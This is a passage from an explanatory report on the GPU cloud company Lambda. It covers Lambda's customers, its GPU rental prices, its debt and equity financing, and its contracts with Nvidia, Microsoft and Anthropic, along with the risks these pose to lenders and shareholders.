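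Lambda's promotional materials and analysts' summaries also name Apple, Tencent, MIT, Stanford and the Department of Defense as customers, according to Lekhi. A customer's logo on a website proves very little about the cloud business, because a university laboratory that once bought a single workstation can appear next to a company that rents hundreds of GPUs. Apple and the Department of Defense were already customers in 2020, when Lambda's cloud was small.

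Customers' spending also varies widely. Lekhi puts Lambda's 2024 revenue at $425 million and its customers at over 10,000, an average of at most $42,500 each. Iambic was spending $6 million to $12 million a year, roughly 140 to 280 times that figure.

### On-demand GPUs in late 2026

In their review, Nanos, Nishball and Patel wrote that Lambda was widely regarded as the best on-demand provider, with the largest fleet. But when they tried to rent a machine, everything was usually sold out. The shortage got worse in early 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), half the providers it asked had nothing left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. AI labs were also renewing contracts for their older chips, which kept those chips off the market.

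By late November there were signs of a surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. SpaceX had cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters by up to 35 percent, and Anthropic was reportedly not renewing its rental of about 50,000 H200s, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). In early December, brokers said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out spare servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

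In the week to 28 November, however, the B200's estimated market price rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H100 and H200 also became more expensive, while the price of the newer B300 fell 5.7 percent.

None of these reports covers Lambda's own on-demand stock, but its prices suggest which GPUs are hardest to get. In October Lambda charged $6.69 for a B200 in an eight-GPU machine, about 30 percent below that late-November market estimate. Unless Lambda has raised its price since, its B200s probably still sell out quickly. Its H100s are more likely to be available, because at $3.99 they cost 13 percent more than the median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October.

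## Long contracts with Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic, and the debt behind them

Customers who rent by the hour can leave at any time, so lenders can't count on their payments. This is a problem for a company whose machines keep selling out and who needs money to buy more. Contracts that last several years make borrowing much easier, and Lambda has built its plans around them since 2025.

### How a contract pays for GPUs

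For example, Lambda's $926 million loan of August 2026 started with a customer committing to rent a set of GPUs for years. Lambda (2026) described the customer only as "an investment-grade offtaker", meaning a buyer that credit-rating agencies consider likely to pay its debts. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the customer was Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips*.

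Lambda borrowed through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for one deal. According to BCR Publishing's *Lambda closes US$926m GPU-backed term loan B at SOFR plus 300bp*, the lenders lent against the GPUs and the rent from them rather than against Lambda's general credit. Moody's rated the loan, but not Lambda as a whole, Baa2, its second-lowest investment-grade rating.

Lambda then buys and installs the servers, and the customer's rent repays the loan. Under the terms Lambda announced, it received 99.5 percent of the principal, or about $921 million, and must repay everything by the end of 2030. The interest rate is three percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars. The Next Web put SOFR plus 2.5 points at roughly 6.8 percent in July, so Lambda probably pays about 7.3 percent. If it repays in equal instalments over 4.35 years, it owes on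 average about half the principal:

$926 million / 2 × 7.3% × 4.35 years = about $147 million in interest

The rent therefore has to cover nearly $1.1 billion in debt payments, as well as power, space and staff. A late installation is expensive because Lambda owes interest before it receives any rent.

### Revenue and backlog

Revenue is what a company earns from services it delivers in a given period. Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so in a growing company it is higher than the past year's actual revenue. Backlog is the value of signed contracts for services not yet delivered.

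Lambda has published no audited accounts, so its figures come from estimates, forecasts and leaks. Deep News' *NVIDIA Invests $1.5 Billion to Rent GPU Servers* (2025) gives its cloud revenue for one quarter, and Sacra's *No side quests for Lambda* estimates its annualised revenue. The company's forecast for 2026 appears in 金融界's *AI算力资本战再升级!英伟达系“新云”Lambda拟融资30亿美元 为算力版图与IPO装填“弹药”* (2026). *輝達投資雲端初創Lambda擬籌40億美元 估值145億美元*, from the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞, attributes the backlog figures to a letter to investors obtained by the Wall Street Journal.

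| Measure | Period or date | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2024 | $425 million | Lekhi |
| Cloud revenue | Second quarter of 2025 | About $114 million | Deep News |
| Annualised revenue | End of 2025 | $760 million | Sacra |
| Expected revenue | 2026 | Over $1.5 billion | 金融界 |
| Backlog | June 2026 | $15 billion | 信報財經新聞 |
| Backlog | September 2026 | $50 billion | 信報財經新聞 |

Lambda would need 33 years to deliver $50 billion of services at $1.5 billion a year. To collect that money on schedule, it would have to grow much larger within a few years.

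A customer's promise to pay usually depends on delivery too. Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the three companies deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

### Share sales and loans since 2024

In April 2024, two months after raising $320 million in its Series C share sale, Lambda arranged to borrow up to $500 million against GPUs for its on-demand cloud, according to Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that advised the lead lender. Its later borrowing shifted towards serving customers with long contracts. J.P. Morgan led a $275 million senior secured credit line for general use (SFNet, 2025), which Lambda enlarged to $1 billion in May 2026. In August, Lambda took on about $1 billion of separate private debt for Nvidia GPUs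 that Microsoft will lease. Stanciuc (2026) attributes the terms of that debt to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg.

| Date | Financing | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Series C shares | $320 million | Latham & Watkins |
| April 2024 | Loan against GPUs | Up to $500 million | Latham & Watkins |
| February 2025 | Series D shares | $480 million | 信報財經新聞 |
| August 2025 | Credit line | $275 million | SFNet |
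| November 2025 | Series E shares | Over $1.5 billion | Lambda |
| May 2026 | Same credit line, enlarged | $1 billion in total | Lambda |
| August 2026 | Loan against GPUs and a contract | $926 million | Lambda |
| August 2026 | Private debt for Microsoft's GPUs | About $1 billion | Stanciuc |
| October 2026 | Share sale under negotiation | Up to $4 billion | 信報財經新聞 |

The May increase added $100 million in new term loans, $300 million that Lambda can draw later and $327.5 million in revolving credit, which Lambda can borrow, repay and borrow again. Lambda can use this money for working capital as well as GPUs, according to Davis Polk's *Lambda $1 billion senior secured credit facility*.

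Sources disagree about Lambda's Series D valuation. The website Nvidia Tracker gives $2.5 billion and credits CNBC, which is weak evidence. The Series E is better documented. TWG Global, a holding company led by Thomas Tull and Mark Walter, led that round, and Sacra's *Lambda Labs* puts the valuation at $5.9 billion, including the new money.

In August 2026 Lambda was discussing selling up to $3 billion in shares at a valuation of $12 billion or more. By October the plan had grown to as much as $4 billion at a valuation of about $14.5 billion, with the investment firms Blackstone and Coatue leading the round. If that valuation excludes the new money, raising the full $4 billion would bring it to about $18.5 billion. As of early December, there was no public sign that the round had closed.

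Lambda intends this to be its last private round before it goes public. In September 2025 it planned to list in the first half of 2026, but managers are now aiming for 2027.

### Nvidia's two leases

In September 2025 The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to rent 18,000 of its own chips from Lambda for $1.5 billion. Dividing that total over four years gives $2.38 per GPU-hour, but there were two leases. One was for 10,000 chips over four years at $1.3 billion. The other was for 8,000 chips at $200 million, over a period that the source did not specify. Only the first gives a usable hourly price:

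$1.3 billion / (10,000 GPUs × 35,040 hours) = $3.71 per GPU-hour

That is close to the $3.49 Lambda was charging for a reserved B200 in October 2025. The second lease comes to $25,000 per chip, which is $2.85 an hour over one year or 71 cents over four. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia signs $1.5 billion deal with cloud startup Lambda* suggests that these chips were probably older or less powerful.

The 18,000 are much more likely to be chips, as The Information reported, than servers, as some retellings, including Deep News', describe them. A typical server holds eight GPUs, so if they were servers, the larger lease would cost 46 cents per GPU-hour, less than Lambda charged for a V100 in 2024.

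Nvidia wanted the larger lease partly for DGX Cloud, a service through which it rents GPUs from cloud companies and sublets them to businesses developing AI. Its own researchers also use the service. The $926 million loan may well finance a later contract with Nvidia, although The Next Web links it to these leases. If the loan financed the $1.3 billion lease, debt payments would leave only about $227 million to cover four years of power, space and staff, or about 65 cents per GPU-hour.

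### Microsoft's contract

Lambda itself announced its Microsoft contract in November 2025, describing it as a multibillion-dollar, multi-year agreement covering "tens of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs, including GB300 NVL72 racks. It did not disclose the price, the exact number of GPUs, the length of the contract or the sites. Stephen Balaban said the two companies had worked together for more than eight years.

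If Microsoft rented 20,000 GPUs for four years at the $3.71 per GPU-hour Nvidia was paying, its "multibillion-dollar" contract would be worth roughly $2.6 billion, or $650 million a year. The contract could easily be several times that size, since Nvidia's leases account for at most a tenth of the $15 billion backlog Lambda had in June 2026.

### Anthropic's $35 billion contract

The largest contract became public at the end of August 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would spend $35 billion on capacity from Lambda at a data centre in Nueces County, Texas. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal Connects Nvidia to Hut 8* gives a six-year term and about 350 megawatts of capacity. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that has moved into AI data centres, is building the site. Lambda buys the chips from Nvidia, installs them and sells the computing power to Anthropic.

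At first the deal rested on unnamed sources, and none of the companies had commented by 2 September, according to w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026). Anthropic has since confirmed it. Its amended filing for its stock market listing includes a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, as the technology analyst Nick Patience noted on 19 November. The six-year term also fits the price:

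$34.9 billion / (6 years × 350 megawatts) = $16.6 million per megawatt per year

*Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that investors disagreed about how much of the demand for neoclouds was real. A customer of this size is strong evidence of real demand. The price is also in line with the market. 22V Research (2026) puts recent deals for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, at about $16 million per megawatt per year.

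Reports conflict over who leases the building. The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) names Lambda, while the Journal names Nvidia. The Journal is probably right. Hut 8 has not named the tenant, but when it announced its first lease at the site in May, it called the tenant a "high-investment-grade company", according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). The same tenant took a second lease in July. The description fits Nvidia far better than Lambda, a young company that was still losing money in 2025. The Financial Times also identified Nvidia as the tenant, according to Outlook Business.

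The second lease covers 352 megawatts and costs $9.8 billion over 15 years, or about $1.9 million per megawatt per year. If Lambda paid the same rent, it would spend about 11 percent of Anthropic's payments on the building. The lease lasts nine years longer than Anthropic's contract, and rent for those years would total about $5.9 billion. If Nvidia is the tenant, it bears the risk of not finding someone else to use the building.

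Patience also found a serious problem in the amended filing. Anthropic can terminate the contract because Lambda missed a lease deadline. It is unclear which lease was late. If Nvidia rents the building from Hut 8, Lambda still needs an agreement with Nvidia to use it, and that agreement may be the late one. Anthropic had the right to terminate on 19 November, but there was no sign that it had.

### Is Lambda still a neocloud?

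Lambda still fits the usual definition of a neocloud, since its main business is renting out GPUs for AI, but it is less of an independent challenger to the hyperscalers than the term suggests. Amazon and Microsoft accounted for nearly half of Lambda's cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to Deep News, and used the GPUs mainly for their own work rather than for their cloud customers. Lambda competes with them for a researcher who wants eight GPUs, but for larger jobs it works more like their subcontractor.

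Lambda also depends a good deal on Nvidia, which sells it all its GPUs, owns some of its shares and rents some of the GPUs back. If the Journal is right about Texas, Nvidia will control the building Lambda needs for its largest contract.

Lambda changed its business to suit these customers. In August 2025 it closed the workstation and server business it had started with. A month later it withdrew its chat assistant and its inference service, which ran trained AI models for customers so they didn't have to manage GPUs themselves. Sacra attributes both closures to scarce GPUs, which Lambda wanted to keep for multi-year contracts with predictable use. Smaller customers can still rent instances and 1-Click Clusters.

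In May 2026 Lambda appointed two leaders with experience of large construction projects. Michel Combes, a former head of the phone company Sprint, replaced Stephen Balaban as chief executive, and John Donovan, who had run AT&T's communications business, became chairman. Stephen Balaban became technology chief and Michael Balaban product chief. Lambda said that Combes would focus on raising capital and building data centres, with a target of 3 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030. Lambda had 47 megawatts in the second quarter of 2025, so its capacity would have to grow about 64-fold in five years.

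### Risks for lenders and shareholders

Critics call the arrangement with Nvidia circular because Nvidia invests in Lambda, Lambda buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia rents some of them back. This can make demand look stronger than it is. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned in June 2026 that the terms of such deals are often poorly disclosed and that companies may pledge the same asset to several lenders. Dina replies on behalf of investors that a supplier's stake in its customers does harm only if the underlying demand isn't real.

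Most of Lambda's demand seems to come from customers other than Nvidia, whose two leases are worth only about 3 percent of the $50 billion backlog. A greater danger is that Lambda can't grow without Nvidia's help. In November Nvidia described its support for neoclouds as "disciplined and selective". According to Patience, Nvidia's commitments now apply only once a neocloud has its own financing and working capacity. Lambda needs help most before it reaches that point.

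GPUs also lose value as Nvidia releases faster ones, and nobody knows what today's chips will earn in 2031. The lenders behind the $926 million loan face little of this risk, because the rent should repay them before the end of 2030. Lambda's shareholders bear the rest. Old chips can keep earning for a long time during a shortage, as the nine-year-old V100 has, but a surplus would probably reduce their earnings before those of newer chips.

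Lambda's debt is large for a company of its size. The credit line and the two August loans total about $2.9 billion, almost twice the revenue it expects for 2026. Sacra estimates that Lambda lost about $175 million over the twelve months to mid-2025, although the loss in the second half of that period was only $24 million. Lambda defends the borrowing by saying that customers had committed to renting the GPUs before it borrowed to buy them. This is true of the August loans, but Lambda can also use the credit line to buy GPUs that have no customer yet.

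In August, investors offered nearly $2 billion for Lambda's $926 million loan, and Lambda cut the interest rate by 0.75 percentage points before the loan closed. Neoclouds pay much more for loans without a specific contract behind them. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15 percent in November, even though the company had just beaten earnings expectations and raised its forecast for the year (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*).

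Lambda would also have to raise far more for Texas than it has borrowed so far. If buying and installing the chips cost half the value of Anthropic's contract (an invented share, for illustration), Lambda would need about $17 billion. That is more than the $14.5 billion valuation under discussion in October.

Finally, Lambda depends heavily on one customer:

$35 billion / $50 billion = 70 percent of the backlog

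The backlog also grew by $35 billion between June and September, so the Anthropic contract accounts for essentially all of the increase. Anthropic can probably afford it, since its listing in November raised about $81.3 billion. But as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, it has promised suppliers roughly $895 billion in all, while its own customers can leave at any time. If their demand fell, Anthropic would have good reason to drop any contract it was free to leave.

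Without Anthropic, Lambda's backlog would fall back to about $15 billion. That is still ten times its expected revenue for 2026, and it includes Microsoft, one of the safest customers from a lender's point of view. But the $14.5 billion valuation investors were discussing in October was based on a $50 billion backlog, before Patience drew attention to Anthropic's right to terminate.
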